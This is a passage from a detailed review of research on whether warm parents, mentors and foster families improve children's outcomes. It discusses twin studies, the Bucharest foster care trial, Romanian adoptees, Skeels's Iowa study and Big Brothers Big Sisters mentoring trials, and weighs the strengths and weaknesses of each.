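Kim-Cohen, Moffitt and colleagues studied 1,116 pairs of five-year-old British twins in *Genetic and environmental processes in young children's resilience and vulnerability to socioeconomic deprivation* (2004). They predicted each child's score from the family's level of deprivation and measured resilience as the actual score minus the predicted score, so a child who scored 100 when the prediction was 90 had 10 points of resilience. Maternal warmth, stimulating activities and an outgoing temperament were associated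 with higher scores than predicted. Genetic differences also accounted for some of the differences in resilience between children. According to Innovations Report's *Nature or nuture?*, stimulating activities, such as long walks or museum visits, still helped after the researchers controlled for genetic effects.

Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues (2004), in *Maternal Expressed Emotion Predicts Children's Antisocial Behavior Problems*, tested warmth more directly, in up to 565 pairs of identical twins from the same British study. Interviewers asked each mother to talk for five minutes about what one twin was like, then about the other twin roughly an hour and a half later. Two trained raters who knew nothing else about the family scored her warmth from the tapes on a scale of 0 to 5, based on her tone of voice, spontaneity and sympathy. Mothers and teachers separately reported on the children's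 aggression and rule-breaking at age five and again at about seven.

| Correlation between warmth at 5 and behaviour problems | Across families | Within identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers' reports, age 5 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Mothers' reports, age 7 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| Teachers' reports, age 5 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Teachers' reports, age 7 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

Between 70% and 86% of the association found across families remained among identical twins. The association with mothers' negativity, such as finding fault with nearly everything a child did, hardly shrank by most of these measures. Genetic differences therefore explain only a small part of the link between a mother's feelings and her child's conduct at this age.

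The link is weak, however. A correlation of 0.12 means that the twin who got more warmth behaved better about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because five minutes of talk is a noisy measure of a mother's feelings, and noise lowers correlations more when researchers compare two similar children. But correlations based on mothers' reports may be too high, because a mother who dislikes one twin may also exaggerate that twin's bad behaviour.

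Differences in the twins' behaviour could also have led to the differences in warmth. Caspi and colleagues therefore tested whether the twin who received less warmth at five behaved worse than the other at seven, after adjusting for any difference in behaviour at five. That twin did, by a small margin (a coefficient of −0.10 on the teachers' reports). The twin who was lighter at birth tended to receive less warmth, but adjusting for birth weight left the coefficient unchanged.

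The researchers also interviewed seven mothers whose identical twins behaved very differently. Some said illness had made them feel differently about the twins. One said that while everyone was worrying about her sick baby, she had detached herself from him and put her feelings into his brother. Other mothers believed that one twin in a pair must be the tomboy and the other the girly one, and one of them had dressed her daughters in blue and pink since they were babies. Treating twins differently because of such a belief is close to random assignment. Illness is more of a problem because birth weight only partly captures it.

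*Does maternal warmth moderate the effects of birth weight* (2004) provides a hint of buffering in the same British twins. Maternal warmth weakened the link between low birth weight and symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, whether mothers or teachers rated the symptoms, but it did not weaken the link between low birth weight and IQ. This kind of interaction does not by itself rule out a genetic explanation.

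Bezek, Shewark and colleagues (2025), in *A person‐centered and genetically informed approach toward characterizing multidomain resilience*, studied 708 twins in Michigan, mostly aged 10 to 17, from neighbourhoods with above-average poverty. They used ten measures of mental health, social life and schoolwork to sort the twins into three groups. About 63% were doing well in every respect, 18% were doing badly in every respect, and 19% had a good social life but more psychological problems.

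Among identical twins, the twin who reported a more nurturing parent tended to be in a more resilient group (a correlation of 0.25), as did the twin with whom the parent reported less conflict (0.20). Neither association was reliably weaker than among unrelated teenagers. Having popular friends was associated with lower resilience among the teenagers as a whole and within fraternal pairs, but not within identical pairs, which suggests a genetic explanation. The association between friends' drug use and resilience disappeared within both kinds of pair.

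But the nurturance result came from the teenagers' reports, and parents' own reports of how nurturing they were did not distinguish the groups. The teenagers also supplied several of the resilience measures, so one who felt low might have rated both life and parents more harshly. The group with psychological problems but a good social life reported the most nurturance. Bezek and colleagues suggested that parents may become warmer when a child is struggling, but the data come from a single point in time and cannot show whether the warmth or the problems came first.

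### Harris's case against parental influence

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued that researchers had greatly overrated parents' influence. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments* (2000), she wrote that the data did not justify rejecting the hypothesis of "zero long-term effects of parenting". She argued that if kind parents have kind children because of shared genes, a correlation between the two is not evidence that upbringing matters. She also held that each influence works only in its own domain, so a child may learn how to behave with his mother and then behave quite differently at school. On this view, a parenting programme that improves behaviour at home may change nothing elsewhere. Harris also denied that differences in how parents treat their children could support the usual view of parental influence.

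Twin studies divide the differences between children into a part due to genes, a part due to the home that twins share, and a remainder that includes measurement error. The usual assumptions are that identical twins share all of the genetic part, fraternal twins share half of it, and both kinds share all of the home part. The home part then equals twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, so it is zero if identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25. Studies of adult personality have often found a home part close to zero, which makes it look as if the family a child grows up in hardly matters.

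Vazquez, Shewark and colleagues (2021), in *The etiology of resilience to disadvantage*, applied the method to 417 pairs of child twins in disadvantaged circumstances.

| Kind of resilience | Genes | Shared home | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| Psychiatric | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Academic | 65% | 0% | 35% |

The bottom row is what Harris would have expected, but the top row is very far from it. The top row is less conclusive than it looks because the same mother reported on both twins. If mothers tend to see their children as alike, the identical and fraternal correlations both rise, which inflates the formula's estimate of the home's effect.

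Twin studies that find no effect of differences between homes could still miss serious harm from neglect. Their estimates describe how much of the variation in a particular sample comes from each source, and most families in most samples provide adequate care. Sandra Scarr's later argument that differences between homes matter little was about homes within the normal range. If one home in fifty were so neglectful that it lowered a child's outcome by a full standard deviation, these homes would add only about 2% to the variation among all children (0.02 × 0.98). A study of a few hundred twin pairs could easily miss that, even though the harm to each neglected child would be large. Such homes may also be missing from the data. The British researchers recruited extra families with young mothers because high-risk families had been less likely to join the twin register.

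A shared-environment estimate of zero in a twin study does not mean that adults have no effect. If a mother favours one twin, twin studies count the effect as nonshared environment. If a child's inherited charm leads a teacher to help him, they count the benefit as genetic, because an identical twin would have the same charm. A heritable outcome can therefore still depend on caring adults.

Harris's point about context is harder to answer. In the British study, teachers reported that the twin who had received less warmth from the mother also behaved slightly worse at school, so some of the difference carried over from home. But the effect was small, and two years is too short to show whether it lasts. A caring adult could still matter even if Harris is partly right. For example, a teacher who helps a pupil get into college is influencing school outcomes from within school.

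### Teachers, counsellors and coaches

Kraft and colleagues compared twins at the same high school, only one of whom had a school mentor, and did the same with pairs who had named each other as best friends and with romantic partners. Friends and partners tend to share ambitions and interests that twins may not. The researchers also compared pupils at the same school, adjusting for many personal, family and neighbourhood characteristics. Among pupils with no mentor, 54% went to college.

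| Compared with | Extra college attendance | Extra years of education |
|---|---|---|
| A twin | 15 points | 0.7 |
| A best friend | 26 points | 0.9 |
| A romantic partner | 12 points (could be chance) | 0.8 |
| Similar pupils at the same school | 13 points | 0.6 |

The agreement between such different comparisons is impressive. Coaches seemed to help at least as much as teachers and counsellors, so the benefit is probably not just good teaching. Mentors mainly affected whether pupils started college. The twin estimate for completing a four-year degree was 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12.

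The twin comparison has several weaknesses. It mixes identical and fraternal pairs, so a twin who was more likeable by nature could still have attracted the mentor. Kraft and colleagues checked nine traits, including popularity, health and closeness to the mother, and found no reliable differences between twins with and without a school mentor. Adjusting for these traits lowered the estimate only from 15 points to 14. But just 202 of the 1,183 twins were in pairs that differed in the relevant way, which leaves a plausible range of about 3 to 28 points. The estimate also depended more on whether someone was 20 or 24 at the interview than a real benefit should. It was about 31 points in the younger half of the sample and −7 in the older half.

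Memory could also have produced some of the effect, because people who had gone to college may have been more inclined to remember a teacher as having made the difference. Kraft and colleagues argued that this bias should be stronger among older participants, who know more about how their lives have turned out, and they found no such pattern. But this is a limited test, because most people aged 18 to 22 already know whether they went to college.

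Poorer pupils seemed to gain more from a mentor in percentage points, but richer pupils gained more in odds ratios. College attendance was 17 points higher with a mentor for pupils one standard deviation below the middle of the socioeconomic scale, and 12 points higher for those one standard deviation above it. Kraft and colleagues called this compensatory, and in percentage points it is buffering. Their figures imply that a mentor raised attendance from about 54% to 71% in the poorer group and from 82% to 94% in the richer one, which gives odds ratios of about 2.1 and 3.2. The poorer pupils were also less likely to have a school mentor (12.5%, compared with 17.5%).

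*The Long‐Term Impact of Natural Mentoring Relationships* followed the same American cohort to ages 33 to 42. People who'd had a natural mentor were better educated, volunteered more and had more close friends than similar people who hadn't. The outcomes differed between people with close mentors, such as grandparents, and those with less close mentors, such as teachers. The analysis controlled for a range of background factors, but it could only match people on what the survey recorded.

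### How much selection takes away

Kraft and colleagues estimated how much unrecorded traits, such as ambition, might affect their result. They assumed that selection on these traits was as strong as selection on the measured ones, and that all traits together could explain 34% of the variation in college attendance, compared with 26% for the measured traits alone. Under these assumptions, the 13-point benefit fell to 9.4 points. Selection on unrecorded traits would have to be about three times as strong as selection on measured traits to eliminate the benefit. The 34% ceiling is a convention, and a higher one would lower the estimate.

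The 13-point gap in college attendance between mentored and unmentored pupils was already adjusted for family income, health and much else, so the 9 points that would remain after allowing for hidden traits are less than 70% of the raw gap. More of the association with a mother's warmth remained, about four fifths, and that estimate compares identical twins, so it needs no assumption about hidden traits. But the warmth effect was small, whereas 9 points of college attendance would be a large effect for one teacher.

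That figure covers only the adult each person considered, years later, to have been the most important in their life. It excludes relationships that failed, whereas a mentoring programme has to count every match it makes. This may partly explain why, as Kraft told The Hechinger Report, the benefits of informal mentors look larger than those of formal programmes.

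## Studies that replace institutional care with a family

In April 2001, researchers in Bucharest began a study that randomly assigned abandoned infants to stay in an institution or move to a foster family. Random assignment avoided the selection problem in the twin and matched studies, where a charming baby may have been more likely than a difficult one to get a committed caregiver. According to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023), it is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care.

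### Foster families by lottery

Many institutions for young children have few staff, and *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes how this leaves children with a rigid schedule, long periods alone and very little attention from caregivers. Children there can have enough food and shelter but nobody who knows them well.

The Bucharest team screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with medical conditions that severely affect development, such as genetic syndromes. The other 136, whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth, were between about 6 and 31 months old. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers drew the names from a hat, with siblings on the same slip of paper. The draw assigned 68 children to foster care and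 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. The team also recruited 72 children of similar ages who had always lived with their own families.

Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest at the time, so the researchers created and paid for a network of 56 foster families. They asked the foster parents to commit psychologically to the child, and to consider the child's time in the institution and stage of development when interpreting the child's behaviour. Social workers supported the families, with regular advice from American clinicians. The 2023 analysis contrasts this approach with the usual American model of foster care, which concentrates on practical needs.

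### The children who stayed

The obvious ethical objection to the trial is that the researchers left 68 small children in institutions they had good reason to think harmful. Their main defence is that the city had so little foster care that most of the children would have stayed in institutions without the trial. The draw allocated new foster places without taking any away. Ethics boards at three American universities and the local child protection commissions approved the study, and each child's legal guardian gave consent. Child protection authorities made all decisions about where the children lived after the draw, and no child stayed in an institution solely because of the study. The trial ended when the children were 54 months old, and the Romanian government then took over support of the foster families.

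This policy of not interfering protected the children but weakened the comparison between the two groups. Romania expanded family care during the study, and by age 18 all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved to a family. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions.

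The researchers nevertheless compared the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever they later lived. This intent-to-treat analysis preserves the benefit of randomisation, because regrouping the children by where they ended up would reintroduce selection bias. But it means the trial compares early, well-supported foster care with a mixture of institutional care and later family care, so it probably understates the difference between growing up in a family and growing up in an institution.

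### Attachment, IQ and mental health

The 2023 analysis combines 7,088 test scores and ratings of 130 of the children, collected from age 30 months to 16 to 18 years. The table gives the average benefit of foster care in standard deviations, and positive numbers indicate better results.

| Outcome | Benefit of foster care | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
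| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Signs of disinhibited social engagement disorder | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

The largest benefit is for reactive attachment disorder, the problem most closely tied to a lack of care. Children with this disorder rarely seek comfort from a caregiver or respond to it, while those with disinhibited social engagement disorder are overfamiliar with strangers. A benefit of 0.61 means that the average foster child had fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder than roughly 73% of the care-as-usual group. For ADHD the figure is 52%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. These are differences in symptoms,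 not in how many children had a diagnosable disorder.

The attachment ratings came from the children's caregivers, and foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institution staff do. IQ tests are less prone to this bias. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) tested 95 of the original children at 18. Average IQ was 73.5 in the foster care group and 64.7 in the care-as-usual group. After allowing for people who scored too low to measure, the estimated difference is 9 points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 17. It falls to 7.3 points after also adjusting for the children's development before random assignment.

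Many early programmes raise children's IQ, but the gain fades after a few years. In this programme the gain lasted 16 years, although the programme was not designed to raise IQ. Young people from the community who had never lived in an institution had an average IQ of 94.8, so foster care closed less than a third of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the community group may have had better nutrition or care before birth.

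Humphreys and colleagues also tested whether the relationship with the caregiver explained the gain. The researchers had filmed each child at 30 and 42 months with their preferred caregiver and rated how sensitive, stimulating and warm the adult was. Differences in these ratings accounted for 4.4 of the 9 points, or 49%. The security of the child's attachment at 42 months accounted for 6.4 points, or 71%. These shares overlap because better care also led to more secure attachment. Height, weight, head size, motor development and the cortisol response did not explain the gain.

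This is good evidence that the relationship matters, though weaker than the evidence for the 9 points. The draw assigned children to families but did not determine how much warmth they received there, and an alert toddler may both bring out more warmth in an adult and do better on tests at 18. Humphreys's group also could not rule out that better food, schools or neighbourhoods were part of the explanation.

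Later results for foster care are mixed. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the foster care group was less irritable at 16. PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* reports that the group was also better at the practical and social skills of daily life at 18. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026) found that, at an average age of 22.6, the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the care-as-usual group. Most of the people whose body mass index had climbed fastest since infancy came from foster care. This fast-climbing group had the highest rate of metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, so rapid catch-up growth after deprivation may harm later health.

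*Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, an independent survey of research on abuse and neglect in institutions, examined six reports from the trial and found some concerns about bias in each. The sample is also small, and no more children can be added to it.

### Earlier and steadier placements

The foster children were between 7 and 33 months old when they moved to their families. Each month of delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at 18, or nearly 10 points for a year's delay, although this result was only borderline statistically significant. In the 2023 analysis, earlier placement was associated with a better combined score for IQ, growth and brain activity, but the association shrank as the children grew up and was no longer clear at 16.

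Researchers did not randomise the age at placement. It mostly reflects how old a child was when the study began, which depends largely on when the child happened to be born. But a child still in an institution at 30 months may be one whom relatives or adopters had passed over. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes that a child who moves at 30 months is older than one who moves at 10 months and has also been deprived for longer, so researchers can't easily tell whether there is a critical age or whether the harm adds up over time.

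Stability, by contrast, seems to matter more as children get older. By the last follow-up, 37 of 65 foster children no longer lived with their original foster family. In early and middle childhood, those who had moved were doing about as well as those who had stayed. In adolescence, those who had stayed were 0.37 standard deviations ahead on IQ, growth and brain activity combined, and had fewer symptoms of mental health problems (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations).

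This result bears on the word "stable" in the Harvard council's claim. *Science Into Policy for the Benefit of Children*, an editorial published with the 2023 analysis, concluded that it is crucial to avoid placement breakdowns wherever possible. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for foster care itself. A teenager who struggles at school or fights at home may wear out a foster family, so the trouble may have caused the move rather than the reverse. The children who stayed and those who moved had been similar before the trial, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

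### Romanian children adopted in England

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom English families adopted from Romania between 1990 and 1992, along with 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom. The study did not assign children at random, but *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that the Romanian children had entered institutions very early and that virtually none left until the government fell in 1989. How long a child stayed therefore depended mostly on the child's age at that time. The average age on entry was about ten days, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, so few parents can have given a child up because of a visible disability.

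*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. Difficulties were common among those who had stayed longer, and often lasted into adulthood. They included autistic-type symptoms, inattention and overactivity, overfamiliarity with strangers, and emotional problems. The sharp difference between the two groups appeared at every age the researchers tested.

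Even so, most of the children with longer deprivation did not develop the most striking of these outcomes, quasi-autism, a pattern of behaviour that resembles autism. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports it in 26 of the 101 children who had spent more than six months in institutions.

The adopters were, on the whole, well-off and highly motivated, as *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* notes. If a devoted family could always undo severe neglect in infancy, these children should have recovered, and many did not do so fully. Nor is the lasting damage confined to behaviour. According to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, adults adopted from Romanian orphanages had abnormal brain structure, which partly explained their lower IQ and greater ADHD symptoms. (Cognitive impairment itself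 did not usually last into adulthood. A group can have a lower average IQ without many of its members scoring low enough to count as impaired.)

The researchers then asked why some adoptees recovered more than others. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) found that symptoms improved more in adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support as children, even after allowing for the length of deprivation. The help may not explain all of this difference, because parents seek help when a child's problems are at their worst, and the worst problems have the most room to improve. But if the help worked, it reduced symptoms beyond what the adoptive parents' care had achieved.

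About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by their early twenties. *Early severe institutional deprivation* found no evidence that those who left differed from those who stayed, so dropout probably does not explain the result.

The abrupt change in outcomes at six months in the English study also helps to explain the Bucharest results. No child in Bucharest reached a study foster family before six months of age, so the trial had no group like the early-adopted children who did so well in England. It could detect outcomes gradually worsening with delay between 7 and 33 months, but not a threshold at six. The Bucharest foster children might have recovered more if they had moved sooner, but the English children also had permanent adoptive homes, whereas more than half of the Bucharest children later left their foster families.

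### Thirteen infants and the women who adopted them

An older, much less rigorous study comes closer to the idea of one caring adult. In the 1930s the psychologist Harold Skeels tested two girls, aged 13 and 16 months, in an Iowa orphanage where one or two adults looked after 12 to 18 children. Their IQs were 46 and 35. The orphanage sent them to an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, where they lived on a ward of women aged 18 to 50. Six months later the girls scored 77 and 87. The women played with them for most of the day, and attendants on their days off took them on car rides and shopping trips.

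Skeels and the physician Harold Dye then moved more infants on purpose. *A Study of the Effects of Differential Stimulation on Mentally Retarded Children* (Skeels and Dye, 1939) reports that the average IQ of the 13 children moved, including the first two, rose from 64 to 92. The average in a comparison group of 12 children who had stayed in the orphanage fell from 87 to 61.

They also compared the 13 children with each other. Nine had formed a close bond with one or two adults, either residents or attendants, who acted as parents to them. These nine gained 33.8 points on average. The other four had friendly contact with many people but no close bond with any one of them, and gained an average of about 13 points (the paper prints 14).

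The method has serious weaknesses:

- Skeels and Dye chose the comparison group only after they had analysed the results of the children who moved. To qualify, a child had to be still in the orphanage at about four, so any who had developed well and found an adoptive home were missing.
- The two groups started 22 points apart. Very low scores tend to rise on retesting and high ones to fall, because both are partly luck.
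- The experiment ended for each child as soon as he tested normal. A child with a true IQ of 85, tested three times with a typical error of 10 points, has about a two in three chance of scoring 90 or more at least once.
- The adults chose their favourites. Infants who were about to develop quickly may have been more appealing.

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. Luck in testing can bring two groups' scores closer together, but it can't by itself reverse their order, as happened here. If the stopping rule had inflated the final scores, they should have dropped later. Seven children were tested again after leaving the ward, and their average was 96 at the end of the experiment and 98 on the later test, though four of them had spent the intervening year in adoptive homes.

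The comparison between the nine children with a special adult and the other four is less reliable. The three children with the lowest starting scores (35, 36 and 46) were all among the nine, and they gained 58, 45 and 49 points. Without them, that group's average gain falls from 33.8 to 25.3 points. This is still nearly twice the gain of the other four, but it compares only six children with four.

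Two of the four had lived on a ward with eight to twelve other young children and made little progress for a year and a half. Staff then moved each of them to a ward where he was the only small child. Skeels and Dye wrote that both made marked gains within six months, but their table shows gains of 8 and 4 points, which is within the normal error of such tests.

Skeels traced the children again as adults. According to *‘Adult Status of Children with Contrasting Early Experience’ by Harold M. Skeels*, Therapeutic Care Journal's summary of his 1966 report, all 13 of the children who had moved were supporting themselves, while only one of the 11 survivors of the comparison group really was. Half of the children who had moved had reached at least the twelfth grade. Half of the comparison group had not reached the third grade, and four of its members still lived in institutions.

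The contrast is very large, but 11 of the 13 children had also been adopted, so the later outcomes reflect both a year or two on the ward and a childhood in a family. The orphanage had judged all 13 unsuitable for adoption before they moved, so the attachment on the ward may have mattered mainly because it led to adoption. In that case, a short relationship could have had a lasting effect by helping the children get a family they would otherwise never have had.

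### What changed along with the caregiver

The Bucharest foster parents took the children home, so the children gained a committed adult at the same time as they left behind the institution's rigid schedule, changing staff and long hours alone. The English adoptees also moved to a new country. The measured gains come from all these changes together, so they can't show how much a devoted adult would have helped a child who stayed in the institution.

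These studies don't match the situation of a girl whose father drinks and whose teacher is kind to her. She still goes home to her father every afternoon, and she spends much less time with the teacher than a foster child spends with a foster mother. The studies also don't cover a caring adult who first appears when a child is ten, since nearly all the children were under four when they moved. They can't show buffering, meaning a greater benefit for children in adversity than for other children, because every child randomly assigned in the Bucharest study had been severely deprived.

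The 13 infants in Iowa come closest to isolating the effect of one adult, since they moved from one institution to another and some of them found a special adult there. But the new institution also had toys, outings, a kindergarten and about 30 women on each ward, and the four children without a special adult made gains too.

The Bucharest data might allow a better test. Some children in the institutions had a preferred caregiver, and the researchers filmed them together. If children with a warm and attentive nurse had higher IQs at 18 than others on similar wards, that would be evidence that one good relationship helps even when the institution stays bad. Humphreys and colleagues reported the link between care and IQ for the foster care and care-as-usual groups together, which does not answer this question. A trial that gave each child one nurse who stayed, without otherwise changing the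 institution, would answer it better, but it would also leave children in institutions, which the Bucharest trial has shown to be worse for them than a family.

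## Trials that give a child a mentor

Foster care in Bucharest changed nearly everything about a child's day, whereas a child in a mentoring programme keeps the same home, school and neighbourhood and sees an extra adult a few times a month. Trials that use a lottery to decide which applicants get a mentor are therefore the most direct test of what one added adult does.

Most of the evidence comes from Big Brothers Big Sisters of America, the country's largest mentoring organisation. In its community programme, a volunteer and a child go out together to eat, play games or ride bikes. Bell and Petkova (2023) report in *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors* that the charity tells volunteers not to tutor the child or buy expensive gifts, so the child mainly gets company.

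### The trial that made mentoring popular

By the early 1990s other groups were offering mentoring more cheaply. According to Youth Today's *The Study That Ignited or Diluted Mentoring* (2007), the charity's head, Tom McKenna, responded by asking a research firm to find out whether his programme had any measurable effect on children.

*Making a Difference* (Tierney, Grossman and Resch, 1995) reports on a trial with 1,138 applicants at eight agencies, nearly all aged 10 to 14. Half could have a volunteer at once, and half went on a waiting list for 18 months. The researchers interviewed 959 of them again at the end, including 487 from the mentoring group. The agencies had found volunteers for 378 of those 487. These pairs had lasted almost a year on average and met about three times a month for about four hours each time, or roughly 140 hours in total.

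Children with mentors were 46% less likely than the others to start using drugs, 27% less likely to start drinking and almost a third less likely to hit someone. They skipped half as many days of school, trusted their parents more and had slightly better grades. Such percentages can make a difference sound larger than it is: if 10 in every 100 children would otherwise have started using drugs, a 46% reduction means about five fewer would start. Mentoring had no reliable effect on stealing, damaging property, time spent on homework or feelings of self-worth. All the results came from the children's own reports, and the children knew whether they had been given a mentor.

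Youth Today called this perhaps the "most influential, most cited and most misused study in youth work". People misused it as proof that any mentoring works. The research firm's president, Gary Walker, warned against this when he reissued the report in 2000, because Big Brothers Big Sisters screened and supervised its volunteers unusually closely. In an earlier study of the charity, 96% of first-year pairs had met at least once in the previous four weeks. In six college-based programmes with little supervision, only 57% of pairs met at all regularly, and mentors in two programmes for young offenders missed more than a third of their weekly meetings.

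### School mentors and shorter trials

The charity also runs a programme in schools, where volunteers see children for shorter periods, such as at lunch. Herrera, Grossman and colleagues, in *Making a Difference in Schools*, tested it with a lottery, mostly among children in the fourth to sixth grades. The mentored pupils skipped less school and misbehaved less there. But DuBois, Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effects of the Big Brothers Big Sisters*, report no reliable improvement in the pupils' drug use, self-esteem or support from friends. The trial lasted only one and a half school years, too short to show what became of the children as teenagers.

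A later trial of the community programme covered 654 children at two agencies. After 13 months, children assigned to the mentoring group reported fewer depressive symptoms, but their own reports showed no benefit on the other academic, social and behavioural outcomes. Their parents reported more improvement, with fewer emotional problems, conduct problems and difficulties with other children. Parents may notice things that children don't report, but they had also applied for a mentor and knew whether their child had got one, so some may have seen the improvement they hoped for.

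### Four years with or without a mentor

DuBois and Herrera's own trial is larger and much longer. Between 2018 and 2020, 17 agencies enrolled 1,358 children with an average age of 12. Three in four could have a mentor straight away, and the rest had to wait four years. The researchers surveyed the children and their parents after 18 months and after four years, and asked the courts and police for arrest records.

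By the end of the trial, 68% of the mentoring group had been matched with a mentor. These children had a mentor for about 25 months in total, but many pairs met rarely. At the 18-month survey, 40% of matched children said they saw their mentor at least every other week, and 28% said less than once a month. Over 25 months, two three-hour meetings a month would add up to about 150 hours, while one 90-minute meeting a month would add up to about 37. The pandemic began during enrolment and kept many pairs apart.

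The table compares everyone offered a mentor with everyone who had to wait, including the children in the mentoring group who never got one.

| After four years | Offered a mentor | Had to wait | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent drinking, drug use or vaping | 18.2% | 31.4% | Very unlikely |
| Violent delinquency | 29.6% | 43.0% | Very unlikely |
| Thoughts of suicide | 16.6% | 28.4% | Very unlikely |
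| Left high school without finishing | 3.1% | 6.9% | Unlikely |
| Property offences | 26.4% | 34.1% | Possibly |
| Arrests in official records | 9.4% | 13.4% | Yes |
| College attendance (193 participants) | 31.3% | 26.7% | Yes |

These results are better than most people in the field would have expected. If the offer of a mentor helped only the children who got one, frequent substance use among them must have fallen from about 31% to 12%. That would be a very large effect from an adult whom many of them saw once a month.

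Yet the mentors made much less difference to whether the children felt supported. Children offered a mentor were 0.16 standard deviations ahead on having a special person who supported them, and 0.13 ahead on having an adult outside the family to talk to about the future, though the second difference could be due to chance. One would expect mentors to affect support more than drug use and fighting, which depend on many other things. The reverse could happen if mentors mainly kept children away from friends who got into trouble, and the mentored group did report fewer such friends.

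Children and parents in the mentoring group may also have answered more positively because they had been given something. Of the 47 secondary outcomes that DuBois and colleagues could analyse, 23 showed a statistically significant difference in favour of the mentoring group, when chance alone would produce only two or three. Either a broad real benefit or a tendency to answer positively would produce that pattern. The researchers think the second explanation unlikely, because they had promised privacy and because several effects appeared only at four years, when just one in five of the mentored group still had a mentor.

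Arrest records don't depend on anyone's mood, but the difference of 4 percentage points, though in the same direction as the other results, is too uncertain to confirm or contradict them. The researchers had named records for only 64% of the children, and they had enrolled far fewer than the 2,500 or so planned in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Big Brothers Big Sisters Mentoring*, the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Arnold Ventures' *Interim Findings from a Randomized Controlled Trial* had earlier reported a reliable 6-point reduction in arrests at 18 months, based on families' reports. Official records later showed arrests for 4.5% of mentored children and 8.3% of the control group, a gap that could be chance.

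Missing answers probably biased the results less. Families on the waiting list were more likely to complete the last survey, perhaps because they were paid an extra $50. The waiting-list children who dropped out had been more violent at the start than those who stayed, which made it harder for the mentored children to look better by comparison. DuBois and colleagues estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each child, and the main results held when they left out the children with missing answers.

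Some effects did fade. At 18 months the mentoring group was ahead on how well the family got on, parental supervision, interest in school and looking into colleges, but by four years none of these differences was reliable. Violence, low mood and grades did not differ between the groups at 18 months but did at four years. The researchers point out that serious violence typically begins at around 16, and most of the children were younger than that at the 18-month survey.

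Arnold Ventures funded the trial and also publishes an evidence review that rates it as well conducted. DuBois chairs the charity's research advisory committee, Herrera sits on it, and both have been paid consultants for the charity. They registered their main outcomes in advance and reported the arrest result prominently, although they later split delinquency into violence and property offences. A repeat of the trial by researchers without these ties would still be useful.

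### Tax records

Bell and Petkova traced children from the 1990s trial in American tax records. Those offered a mentor were 10 percentage points more likely to have gone to college, close to the 13 points Kraft and colleagues found for teachers and coaches whom pupils had met on their own. The two groups earned about the same by their early thirties, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain of up to 18%.

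DuBois and colleagues report that the college difference was no longer reliable in a 2024 version of the paper once the full set of background measures was included. Children on the waiting list could get a mentor after the first 18 months, which would shrink any real difference, but few seem to have done so. In a later survey of 296 participants, 8.5% of the waiting-list group had ever had a match of a year or more, compared with 56.7% of the mentoring group.

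Bell and Petkova used records from the charity's Boston office to compare the earnings of applicants who got a mentor with those of applicants who never did. The mentored applicants earned 19% more between the ages of 20 and 25. Boston did not assign mentors by lottery, so the validity of the comparison depends on why some children never got one. In the newer trial, agencies gave reasons for each child they had failed to match by 18 months. In 53% of cases the family had moved away, withdrawn or lost touch, and only about a third were due to a shortage of suitable volunteers. Families that lose touch may well be having a harder time than those that stay in contact, and their children might earn less later with or without a mentor.

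The charity announced the research in a press release titled *First-of-its-kind study reveals mentorship as a cost-effective solution to drive socioeconomic mobility* (2025). The case for higher earnings depends on evidence from Boston, though, and the randomised data neither support nor rule out an increase.

### Matches that ended early

In 2002 Jean Grossman, who had worked on the 1995 report, and the psychologist Jean Rhodes reanalyzed its data by how long each child's match had lasted. Compared with children on the waiting list, those whose matches ended within three months had declined in self-worth and in how able they felt at school. Grossman and Rhodes suggested that these children felt rejected. In later interviews by other researchers, many children whose matches had ended unexpectedly described sadness and disappointment.

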